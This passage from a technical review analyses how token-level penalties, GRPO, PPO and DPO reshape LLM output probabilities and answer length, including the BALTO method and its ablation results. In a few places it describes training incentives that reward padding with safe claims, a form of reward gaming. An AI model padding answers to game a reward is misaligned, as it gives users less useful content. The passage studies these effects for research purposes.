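| 20 claims, 2 false | −2 (−1.51) | 8 (−1.51) | 3.4 (−0.06) |
| 20 claims, 1 false | −1 (−0.30) | 9 (−0.30) | 4.7 (+0.53) |
| 20 claims, none false | 0 (+0.90) | 10 (+0.90) | 6 (+1.11) |
| Empty | 0 (+0.90) | 10 (+0.90) | 0 (−1.58) |

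Adding 10 to every answer's reward leaves the empty answer tied with the flawless one. Rewarding correct claims ranks the empty answer last. In whole-answer GRPO, it therefore matters whether the reward rises with correct content, not whether it is positive.

GRPO also discards the scale of rewards, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Che and colleagues consider a group in which all but one of the samples are refusals. In a group of eight, the one answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. A penalty of 9 should make the model answer only when it is at least 90% sure, but in such groups the effective threshold is 50%.

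Adding a constant to the reward for each token or step favours longer answers, and subtracting one favours shorter answers, because the total adjustment grows with length. For example, adding 0.01 per token gives a 400-token answer an extra 4 and an empty answer nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw the effect of subtraction when they deducted the group's average step reward at every step. The deductions accumulated, so solutions with fewer steps scored higher, and the model ended up writing its whole solution as a single step. Subtracting a baseline once from the return avoids this.

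The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts an average from every step reward before summing the later ones. Suppose each step is one claim, each false claim gets a penalty of −1, and 10% of the group's claims are false. After subtracting the average (−0.1) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.3), a correct claim gets +0.33 and a false one −3. Adding a claim then raises the expected total reward if its chance of being false is below 10%, the group's error rate. The normalized feedback therefore rewards safe claims, including padding, even though the original rewards were penalty-only. If training lowers the error rate, the threshold falls too, and some claims that used to raise the expected total start to lower it.

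### Where the argument does not apply

The stopping argument applies only when ending an answer avoids later penalties. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) studied a case where stopping doesn't avoid the penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four problems it never solved, so every solution received −0.5 at its end. PPO's loss fell as the solutions grew longer.

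They attribute this to PPO, which commonly gives a distant reward less weight and then averages over the answer's tokens. With the usual setting, a final penalty of 1 averages about 0.2 per token in a 100-token answer and 0.02 in a 1,000-token one. They conclude that PPO then favours longer answers when the final reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. This doesn't contradict the stopping argument, because their penalty arrived whenever the solution ended, so stopping early couldn't avoid it. When each false claim is penalised, stopping earlier reduces the number of penalties.

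The argument also requires that later rewards affect earlier choices, as they do when the trainer computes returns, uses a learned estimate of future reward, or gives the whole answer one score. In the method of Li and colleagues, each token gets a preset advantage, so later rewards don't affect earlier choices. In a penalty-only version of their method, the end-of-answer token always gets an advantage of 0. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the decision to stop before a risky claim, or penalize the decision to continue when the model goes on to make an error.

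The totals in Li and colleagues' full method also don't indicate whether an answer is padded. When an answer contains both correct and wrong factual tokens, its advantages sum to zero however many correct tokens it has. In an answer with five wrong tokens, each correct token gets +0.1 if there are 50 of them and +0.05 if there are 100. Every token in an error-free answer gets 0, which Li and colleagues chose to avoid rewarding redundant safe claims. If preset penalties do shorten answers, it must be because of how the update redistributes the probability it takes from wrong tokens.

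## Theory: where probability goes when only errors are penalised

It is easiest to see where the probability taken from a wrong token goes by looking at a single update in which that token has an advantage of −1 and every other token in the answer has an advantage of 0.

### One update at one position

A language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a number called a logit, $z_v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

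$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

For a penalised token $w$, the slope of $\log p_w$ is $1-p_w$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_v$ with respect to the logit of any other token $v$. The policy-gradient update multiplies these slopes by the advantage, −1, and by a step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta z_w = -\eta\,(1-p_w), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,p_v \quad (v \neq w).$$

The wrong token's logit falls, and each other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) proves the same rule for any negative advantage, whose size only scales the changes. The rule describes direct changes to the logits, but training adjusts the parameters that produce them, so an update also affects other positions and answers.

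Suppose a model is about to state the year a company was founded. It gives the wrong year a probability of 0.50, the right year 0.30, a hedge such as "around" 0.15, and the end-of-answer token 0.05. With a step size of 1, penalties on the wrong year change these probabilities as follows.

| Token | Start | After one penalty | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
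| Right year | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Hedge | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| End of answer | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The first penalty raises the probability of the right year by 13 percentage points, the hedge by 4 and the end of the answer by less than 1. After three penalties, the model is less likely to end the answer at this point than it was at the start. The right year gains without being rewarded because it was already the most likely alternative. In such cases, a penalty alone can correct an error.

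Real updates are much smaller than this, and PPO's usual limit would stop the first one once the wrong year's probability fell below 0.40. Penalties also become rarer as the wrong year becomes less likely, because a trainer can penalise only what the model writes. At a probability of 0.04, the wrong year appears in about one answer in 25.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but a few usually hold nearly all the probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows that, in this case, most of the probability taken from a penalised token goes to the other likely tokens. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a stronger penalty never spreads the remaining probability more evenly and usually concentrates it. In the example, the right year's share of the probability outside the wrong year grows from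 60% to 64%, 70% and 78%.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) derives a similar rule to explain why training on wrong answers alone can work in mathematics. Its loss uses a token's probability instead of the usual log probability, which multiplies every change by the penalised token's probability. It therefore has little effect on errors that are already unlikely, a difference that matters for the side effects described below.

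Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found indirect evidence that models are often close to answering correctly. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, an open model, on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. They then chose the option whose probability under the first copy was highest relative to its probability under the second. Accuracy reached 81%, compared with 66% for the copy trained on correct answers alone and 60% for the original model. A few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so they conclude that it already had the knowledge but plausible errors had kept it from answering correctly.

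That experiment didn't use penalties to lower any token's probability, and it covered only multiple-choice questions. The second copy may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help on a test but not when writing an answer. The result makes the favourable case plausible but doesn't show that penalties cause it.

### When the model has no good alternative

Now suppose the model gives the right year a probability of only 0.05. It gives one wrong year, A, 0.50 and another, B, 0.25. The hedge has 0.15, and the end of the answer has 0.05. The trainer penalises A when the model writes it, then B, and then A again.

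| Token | Start | After a penalty on A | Then on B | Then on A again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year A | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Wrong year B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Hedge | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Right year | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| End of answer | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The first penalty mostly moves probability from one error to another, and the second partly reverses that shift. The hedge becomes more probable with each penalty because it is the most likely token that the checker never marks. After three penalties, it is the most likely token overall. The resulting answer would contain fewer errors and fewer facts, though it might be no shorter.

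The right year and the end of the answer gain equally because they started with equal probabilities. The update doesn't depend on which alternative is correct or which would shorten the answer. One local step therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write instead, and doesn't by itself favour ending the answer.

The end-of-answer token is rarely likely in the middle of a sentence, where most wrong figures and names appear. Even 0.05 overstates its probability just after "founded in". At the start of a sentence, however, it may be a likely choice. The effect on length therefore depends on how precisely the checker marks errors. If it marks only the wrong year, the alternatives at the penalised position are other years and vaguer words. If it marks the whole sentence, the sentence's first token also receives −1, and the end-of-answer token may well be the most likely alternative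 there. With a probability of 0.30 and the same competition as in the first example, it would rise to 0.43. Marking whole sentences could therefore shorten answers even though marking single words would not.

### The squeezing effect

Penalties on unlikely tokens can take probability from tokens that received no penalty. For a small step, the softmax rule implies that an unpenalised token $v$ gains probability only if

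$$p_v + p_w > \sum_u p_u^2.$$

The sum on the right is large when one token holds most of the probability. If the penalised token is the most likely one, every other token meets this condition and gains probability. If the penalised token is unlikely and another token dominates, the dominant token can gain probability while all the others lose it.

For example, suppose the model gives the hedge a probability of 0.80, the right year 0.15, the end of the answer 0.04 and the wrong year 0.01. Penalising the wrong year with a step size of 1 changes these to 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.002. The hedge gains nine percentage points, about six of them from the right year and less than one from the wrong year. Penalising a rare error therefore makes the correct answer much less likely, and also makes the model less likely to stop.

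Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the penalised output always loses probability and that the most likely alternative always gains it. They also report that the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more concentrated and when the penalised output was already unlikely. Part of the reason is the factor $1-p_w$, which makes a penalty move the logit of a 1% token almost twice as far as that of a 50% token. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found the same imbalance in reinforcement learning, where unlikely tokens produced disproportionately large updates.

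Ren and Sutherland's experiments on language models used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a preference-tuning method, rather than policy gradients. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to widen the gap in log-probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. People or other models had written the answers in advance, so many were unlikely under the model being trained. During DPO, the probability of every type of response they tracked fell, including the preferred answers. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data.

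Researchers have suggested that squeezing, the concentration of probability on the output a model already favours, explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference tuning. The favoured output could be a repetitive passage, a confident error, a hedge or a brief refusal, so squeezing has no fixed effect on length.

Their remedy was to train the model to produce both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This made the rejected answers more likely, so penalising them later caused less squeezing. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons against those of the ordinary pipeline with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude.

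Policy-gradient methods offer some protection because they penalise answers that the model has recently sampled, so unlikely tokens are rarely penalised. A token with a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty in about one sample in a hundred, whereas a fixed dataset would penalise it on every pass. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that negative updates on a model's own samples behave similarly to those on outside data when the correct solution is unlikely. Under the softmax rule, penalising a sampled error can also make the right answer less likely. Suppose one wrong year has a probability of 0.65, another has 0.30 and the right year has 0.05. The model will often write the second wrong year, and a penalty on it with a step size of 1 lowers the right year to 0.04 and raises the first wrong year to 0.86.

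### Effects on similar tokens and contexts

So far the update has changed one position at a time. In a real model, the network summarises the prompt and the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and the final layer computes each token's logit from it. If training changed only the final layer, a penalty in context $h$ would change the logits in another context $h'$ by

$$\Delta z_v(h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{h \cdot h}\,\Delta z_v(h).$$

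The more similar the two hidden states are, the more of the change carries over. Penalising "1998" for one company can therefore lower the probability of "1998" for a similar company that was founded that year. Errors that span several tokens create the same problem. In the revenue example, a penalty on "11.4%" also covers the percent sign, which is part of the correct "14.1%".

This could lead to shorter answers. A checker often marks figures, dates and names as errors, but it never marks the end-of-answer token. If the penalties spread from wrong statements to similar tokens and contexts, they could make the model less likely to begin a specific statement, leaving more probability for hedges or stopping. This is a hypothesis about the combined effect of many updates, and the research below supports only its first part, that penalties spread.

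Preference tuning can make the preferred answer less likely than it was before training, even as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows as intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiments, each run used one prompt and answers of a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to variants of "Yes". The final layer stores a list of numbers for each token, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Pushing down "Never" therefore also pushed down "No", and the difference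 between their lists pointed towards a token with the opposite meaning.

For longer answers, their theory predicts more displacement when the hidden states of the two answers are similar. They measure this with a score called CHES. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden states across the preferred answer and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one,

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - H^+ \cdot H^+.$$

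Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and the probability of preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores. The score also depends on length. For Llama-3-8B on one dataset, over 99% of the products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected answer usually meant a higher score. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one.

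They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal while raising that of another. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate no longer fell.

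In that experiment, penalising some refusals made the model refuse less in general. Penalising some factual statements could likewise make a model state fewer facts, though Razin and colleagues didn't test this. DPO also differs from token-level penalties because it pushes down the entire rejected answer, while a precise checker penalises only a few tokens of it.

### Displacement in policy-gradient training

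In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in GRPO. They sampled eight answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers. For each problem, they restored the original model, applied one GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. It often rose only slightly and sometimes fell. When they set all negative advantages to zero, the probability of correct answers generally rose much more.

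The worst cases involved wrong answers that were almost right, or that had the right result in the wrong format. GRPO also penalises the steps these answers share with correct ones. Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty on the tokens that did most to lower the probability of correct answers, which improved accuracy on held-out problems. However, in one comparison, removing every penalty by training only on positive advantages gave an average score 1.3% lower than ordinary GRPO.

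These findings support penalising single tokens and show that displacement can occur even when the model wrote the answers itself. The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) therefore analyses DPO and GRPO within one framework.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest test of whether displacement shortens answers. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, they trained small Qwen models with GRPO to answer factual questions using a search engine. The probability of correct responses first stagnated, then declined slowly while the reward was still rising, and fell sharply after about 120 steps. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, so training penalised many good searches. Response length stayed nearly constant as the probabilities declined, though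 the models eventually produced random tokens. Displacement ruined these models without first shortening their responses, which is evidence against length collapse being its usual result. However, the penalties covered whole responses and the task had a definite final answer, so longer factual answers could behave differently.

### Tokens that follow an unlikely error

An error can also affect training through the tokens that come after it. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) studied this in mathematics with μ-GRPO, a method that generates a large batch of answers and reuses it for 1,024 updates, compared with about four in standard GRPO. Learning levelled off early with the usual limit on probability changes, while loosening the limit made the model improve quickly and then collapse.

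Before the collapse, some tokens in low-scoring answers had become extremely unlikely. Tian and colleagues looked for penalised tokens whose probability had dropped below one ten-thousandth of what it was when the model wrote the answer. Excluding only those tokens from the update didn't prevent the collapse, but excluding the other tokens that came after the first of them did.

The updated model would almost never write the beginning of such an answer. GRPO checks only how much each token's own probability has changed, given the text before it, and many of the later tokens pass that check. The algorithm therefore keeps making large updates in a context the model now rarely reaches, and because parameters are shared, these updates also change the model's behaviour in other contexts.

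With penalty-only token feedback, most tokens after an error have an advantage of 0, so they contribute nothing. The risk remains for later tokens of the same error, such as ".4%" after "11", and for any further errors. The risk also depends on reusing old data. When Tian and colleagues refreshed the answers every four updates, no token in a penalised answer fell below the threshold. They measured accuracy, not length, so their result explains how penalties can destabilise training but not whether they shorten answers.

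### Dividing the update by the answer's length

One common feature of the training algorithm has the opposite effect and favours longer wrong answers. The original GRPO divides each answer's update by its length, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. The penalty on the end-of-answer token is therefore ten times as large in a 100-token wrong answer as in a 1,000-token one, which discourages the model more strongly from ending the shorter answer. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours shorter ones.

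Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they listed, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each method. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter in testing, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO changes two parts of the formula, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the change in length is in the direction the theory predicts.

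Other studies differ on how much the bias matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO's averaging, although hard problems could also produce long, wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where the updates from correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that limits change per answer instead of per token.

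That balance disappears when a trainer uses only wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on them encourages longer outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a consistent result from a related method, in which a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers.

These results come from penalising every token of a wrong answer. When only the wrong tokens are penalised, the end-of-answer token has an advantage of 0, so dividing by length can't directly discourage the model from stopping. But dividing by length does weaken the correction of errors in long answers. An advantage of −1 on a wrong figure counts as −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.0025 in a 400-token one. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, as the GRPO variant DAPO does, gives both errors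 the same weight.

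## Ablation experiments on rewarding correct tokens

To test penalty-only feedback, Li and colleagues ran an ablation in which they trained Qwen3-8B with the same penalties on wrong tokens and varied only the advantage of the correct tokens. They set this advantage to zero, 0.3, 1, or a value chosen to offset the penalties in the same answer. With zero, the model made more errors and stated fewer claims than with the offsetting value. The fixed rewards of 0.3 and 1 mostly restored the number of claims but also brought back many of the errors.

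### How BALTO sets the advantages

The full method is Balanced Token-level Policy Optimization, or BALTO. For each training prompt, the model writes eight answers. A larger model, the evaluator, compares each answer with the reference documents. It lists the answer's claims, finds the matching passage for each, and labels the claim as correct, contradicted or fabricated. For every wrong claim, it also copies the shortest piece of text that contains the error, which in the revenue answer would be "11.4%".

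The training software then looks for that text in the answer. It tries an exact match first, then ignores formatting marks, spaces and punctuation, because the evaluator may not copy perfectly. If it can't isolate the error, it marks the whole claim as wrong. Asking the evaluator to quote the error as well as give a verdict made checking 3% slower, or about 0.12 seconds per answer, which Li and colleagues estimate adds 1% to training time. Locating errors therefore takes little extra time for a trainer who already checks claims.

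If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ correct factual tokens, each token gets the advantage

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it is part of an error},\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it is a correct factual token},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With this balanced compensation, the positive advantages add up to $N^-$ and cancel the penalties. In an error-free answer, $N^-$ is 0, so every token gets an advantage of 0. If an answer has wrong tokens but no correct factual ones, it gets only the penalties.

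Take an answer with 3 wrong and 97 correct factual tokens. The four versions in the ablation would treat it as follows.

| Version | Advantage of each correct token | Sum over correct tokens | Sum over wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Balanced compensation | 0.031 | 3 | −3 |
| Fixed 0.3 | 0.3 | 29.1 | −3 |
| Fixed 1 | 1 | 97 | −3 |

Even the smaller fixed reward is about ten times what balanced compensation gives each correct token. Halving the balanced value would make the answer's advantages sum to −1.5, and doubling it would make them sum to +3. Both sums are much closer to zero than the sum under either fixed reward.

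The balanced value is small only when errors are rare. In an answer with 30 wrong tokens and 10 correct ones, each correct token would get +3, three times the size of a penalty. Marking a whole claim also raises the value. If the 3 wrong tokens belong to a claim with 12 factual tokens and the software marks all 12, nine correct tokens are penalized too. The penalties then total −12, and each of the other 88 tokens gets 0.136, more than four times what it would get if only the 3 wrong tokens were marked.

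False alarms have a similar effect. When the evaluator flags a true figure in an error-free answer, the answer no longer gets 0 on every token, and training pushes the model away from a correct statement. Human reviewers found that about one in five flagged claims was correct. As the model makes fewer real errors, false alarms could make up a growing share of the penalties.

### Results with Qwen3-8B

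The experiment used three datasets in which the answer must agree with supplied evidence. ConFiQA supplies passages that contradict well-known facts, to test whether the model follows the passage or what it learned in training. RAGTruth contains several kinds of tasks based on source documents, and FinLLM-Eval contains questions about financial figures. Each cell below gives faithfulness (the percentage of answers with no false claim), then informativeness (the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer).

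| Version | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.2 / 100 | 40.4 / 100 | 34.6 / 100 |
| Penalty only | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| Fixed 0.3 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
| Fixed 1 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |
| Balanced compensation | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

Penalties alone more than doubled faithfulness on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The model still matched the untrained model's claim count on 36% to 92% of questions, so it did not resort to saying almost nothing. But balanced compensation improved both faithfulness and informativeness more than penalties alone in all three datasets. Its advantage in informativeness was 4 percentage points on ConFiQA, 7 on RAGTruth and 22 on FinLLM-Eval.

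The gap on FinLLM-Eval is too large to explain by the choice of questions. Every percentage for the Qwen models on that dataset corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 133, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, the balanced model matched the untrained model's claim count on 77 questions, and the penalty-only model did so on 48. However, Li and colleagues report only one result per version, so the ablation doesn't show how much the figures would change if they repeated the training.

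The informativeness score alone doesn't prove that penalties removed true statements. A model that copied the untrained model's FinLLM-Eval answers and deleted every false claim would score 100% on faithfulness but only 34.6% on informativeness, because the other 65.4% of answers would have fewer claims than before. The penalty-only model's informativeness was similar, at 36.1%. The comparison with balanced compensation is stronger evidence, because that model gave more error-free answers and still maintained its claim count more often. Penalty-only training therefore probably left out some content that the same model could have stated correctly.

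The evidence that penalties reduce informativeness comes mainly from FinLLM-Eval, where the untrained model made the most errors, and is weaker on the other datasets. An unchanged model would score at least 50%, and more if there were ties, so the 64.0% score on RAGTruth is compatible with no loss of content. On ConFiQA, all four trained versions scored above 90%, probably because its answers contain few claims and ties are common.

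With a fixed reward of 0.3, faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval was 40.6%, only about eight more faithful answers out of 133 than without training. Correct tokens made up so much of the update that they nearly cancelled the benefit of the penalties. Raising the reward from 0.3 to 1 further increased informativeness on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. Faithfulness also rose on those two datasets but fell on ConFiQA. A simple trade-off between saying more and making errors doesn't explain this pattern, and some of it could be chance because each version was run only once.

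Li and colleagues write that the larger fixed reward occasionally made answers more verbose. Informativeness is only a count of claims, so it can't show whether the extra claims were padding, either with the larger reward or in the balanced model's answers.

### Comparison with whole-answer GRPO

Li and colleagues also trained the model with ordinary whole-answer GRPO. One version scored an answer 1 if it had no false claims and 0 otherwise. The other scored an answer by the share of its claims that were correct.

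| Qwen3-8B, trained with | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, error-free or not | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| Penalty only | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| Balanced compensation | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

GRPO with the share of correct claims as the reward beat penalty-only feedback on both measures in every dataset. Locating errors precisely was therefore not enough to improve on a whole-answer score. Unlike penalty-only feedback, whole-answer GRPO gives positive advantages to answers that score above the group's average.

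Balanced compensation had the highest faithfulness. It led the better GRPO version by 6.4 points on RAGTruth, where it was slightly less informative, and by 0.8 points on FinLLM-Eval, or about one answer in 133. Its gain on FinLLM-Eval was clearer in informativeness, at 57.9% against 51.1%.

The judge model, DeepSeek-v3.2, preferred the answers from GRPO with the share of correct claims as its reward to BALTO's in only 37.2% of comparisons on both RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The judge could also declare ties, which the formula doesn't count as wins, so BALTO didn't necessarily win the other 62.8%.

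The same comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different developer, gave a similar result on RAGTruth. BALTO scored 96.7% for faithfulness and 69.1% for informativeness, compared with 91.3% and 53.6% for GRPO with the share of correct claims as its reward. On FinLLM-Eval, BALTO was more faithful (76.3% against 69.9%) but less informative (63.4% against 67.7%). These runs support the full method on a second model family, but they don't test the positive advantages separately because they include no penalty-only version.

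### Weaker results with the smaller model

On two of the three datasets, Qwen3-4B had a lower Q-Score with balanced compensation than with no training. Q-Score, the product of faithfulness and informativeness, fell from 62.2% to 53.3% on RAGTruth and from 57.1% to 37.3% on FinLLM-Eval. Faithfulness rose sharply, to 94.0% and 88.7% respectively, but informativeness was only 56.7% and 42.1%.

Part of this fall comes from the untrained model's automatic 100% for informativeness. If that model answered the FinLLM-Eval questions again and ties were rare, its Q-Score would be about 29%, below BALTO's 37.3%. Even so, the trained model made fewer claims than the untrained one on 58% of questions. Some of the missing claims were no doubt false, but balanced compensation doesn't guarantee that answers will contain as many claims as before training.

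Whole-answer GRPO lost more informativeness when it rewarded only error-free answers, scoring 21.3% on RAGTruth and 23.3% on FinLLM-Eval. The version that rewarded the share of correct claims also had a lower Q-Score than BALTO on both datasets. On FinLLM-Eval, the judge preferred that version's answers to BALTO's in 57.7% of comparisons, even though BALTO was 10.5 points more faithful and about equally informative. Something that claim counts don't measure, possibly style or choice of facts, made BALTO's answers less appealing to the judge.

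ConFiQA reveals a different problem, because Li and colleagues also scored its answers with a fixed matching rule that doesn't involve the evaluator. If $P_c$ is the percentage of answers that match the supplied passage and $P_o$ the percentage that match the original, real-world fact, accuracy is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{P_c - P_o + 100}{2}.$$

For Qwen3-4B, balanced compensation raised faithfulness from 80.3% to 99.0% but accuracy only from 36.8% to 38.6%. At 38.6% accuracy, matches with the real-world fact outnumbered matches with the passage by 22.8 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with nearly every answer being faithful to the passage. The matching rule may misclassify answers that mention both facts, or the evaluator, which also provided the training signal, may be missing errors. The two measures agreed better for Qwen3-8B, where faithfulness rose from 68.2% to 97.5% and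 accuracy from 70.6% to 80.2%.

### Evidence on answer length

Li and colleagues do not report answer lengths, but a further test of the full method allows a rough estimate. On MT-RAG, a set of conversations with reference documents, they compared the words in each answer with those in a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Dividing recall by precision therefore gives the answer's length relative to the reference.

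| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.03 | 44.69 | 1.28 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 39.16 | 44.40 | 1.13 |
| BALTO | 40.75 | 47.39 | 1.16 |

These are averages over many answers, so the last column is only approximate. It suggests that BALTO made answers about 9% shorter, yet they covered slightly more of the reference. This shortening would be desirable, and it is some evidence against heavy padding. The test didn't include penalty-only feedback, so it can't show whether that version shortened answers more.

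Other settings can also shorten answers. Deng and colleagues report that a 4,000-token context window, too small for one of their models, made its responses progressively shorter during GRPO training. An experiment on penalties would also need to rule out such causes.

### Why balanced compensation might help

Li and colleagues explain the method as moving probability from unsupported content to faithful content, but the zero sum doesn't do this directly, because the softmax update moves probability only between the alternatives at one position. The probability that "11.4%" loses goes to continuations such as "14.1%", and the probability that "$820 million" gains later in the answer comes from other amounts that could have appeared there.

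Equal total advantages can produce unequal logit changes, because each change also depends on the token's probability. The logit of a wrong token with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of −1 falls by 0.5 times the step size. The logit of a correct token with a probability of 0.95 and an advantage of 0.031 rises by only 0.0015 times the step size. In the example with 3 wrong and 97 correct tokens, the advantages cancel exactly, but the direct changes would add up to 1.5 times the step size for the wrong tokens and 0.15 times for the correct ones.

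A local version of the earlier threshold argument explains the results for fixed rewards better than those for balanced compensation. When the alternative to a figure is a vague word with an advantage of 0, training favours the figure if its risk of error is below the same limits as before, about 23% for a fixed reward of 0.3 and 50% for a fixed reward of 1. This fits the larger number of claims and errors with fixed rewards. With balanced compensation of 0.031, the limit is only 3%, and it would be lower still if the average included error-free answers, which earn nothing. Balanced compensation should therefore give results close to those of penalty-only feedback, but on FinLLM-Eval it scored 22 points higher on informativeness and 14 points higher on faithfulness.

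One position can affect another only through the parameters they share. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) builds on the analysis of GRPO by Deng and colleagues. Its central theorem adds up the influence of every token in the wrong answers on every token in a correct answer. This influence depends on how similar the model's hidden states and prediction errors are at the two positions. The theorem counts tokens in other correct answers with the opposite sign, so they can offset the harm from the wrong answers.

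This suggests a more plausible reason why balanced compensation might help. If penalising one wrong percentage makes the model less likely to write percentages in similar contexts, rewarding the correct percentages in the same answer could reverse that effect. The positive advantages would only need to be large enough to offset the side effects, so the advantages would not have to sum to exactly zero. This explanation also fits the large gain on FinLLM-Eval, where correct and wrong tokens are often both figures. But it remains a hypothesis, because Li and colleagues did not measure how the probability of correct tokens changed.

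One of their comparison methods, DPO, offers indirect support. They made its training pairs by correcting the untrained model's wrong answers with as few changes as possible, so the preferred and rejected answers were nearly identical. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that, with such similar pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected answer will also lower that of the preferred one. On RAGTruth, DPO's informativeness was 11.6%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, which used the corrected answers without penalising the originals. The difference was much smaller on FinLLM-Eval (60.2% against 70.7%), and DPO was more informative than fine-tuning on ConFiQA. The severity of spillover from penalties could therefore vary widely between settings.

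The ablation also does not separate the effect of balancing the reward from the effect of its size. Compensation of 0.031 per token is far smaller than the fixed rewards and, unlike them, grows with the number of errors. A fixed reward of 0.03 would give the example answer a positive total of 2.9, nearly the same as balanced compensation. Comparing the two over full training runs would show whether adjusting the reward to each answer has any benefit.

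Li and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that PPO could use these values as token rewards instead of advantages. If the trainer added the rewards up without discounting later ones, an answer with 3 wrong and 97 correct tokens would have a total of 0, the same as an error-free answer, so maximising the total would not discourage errors. Balanced compensation works by treating each token separately, so its success in PPO would depend on how much more weight the advantage estimates gave to nearby rewards than to later ones.

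### What the two theorems prove

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about the noise and strength of BALTO's updates. Neither is about answer length or informativeness.

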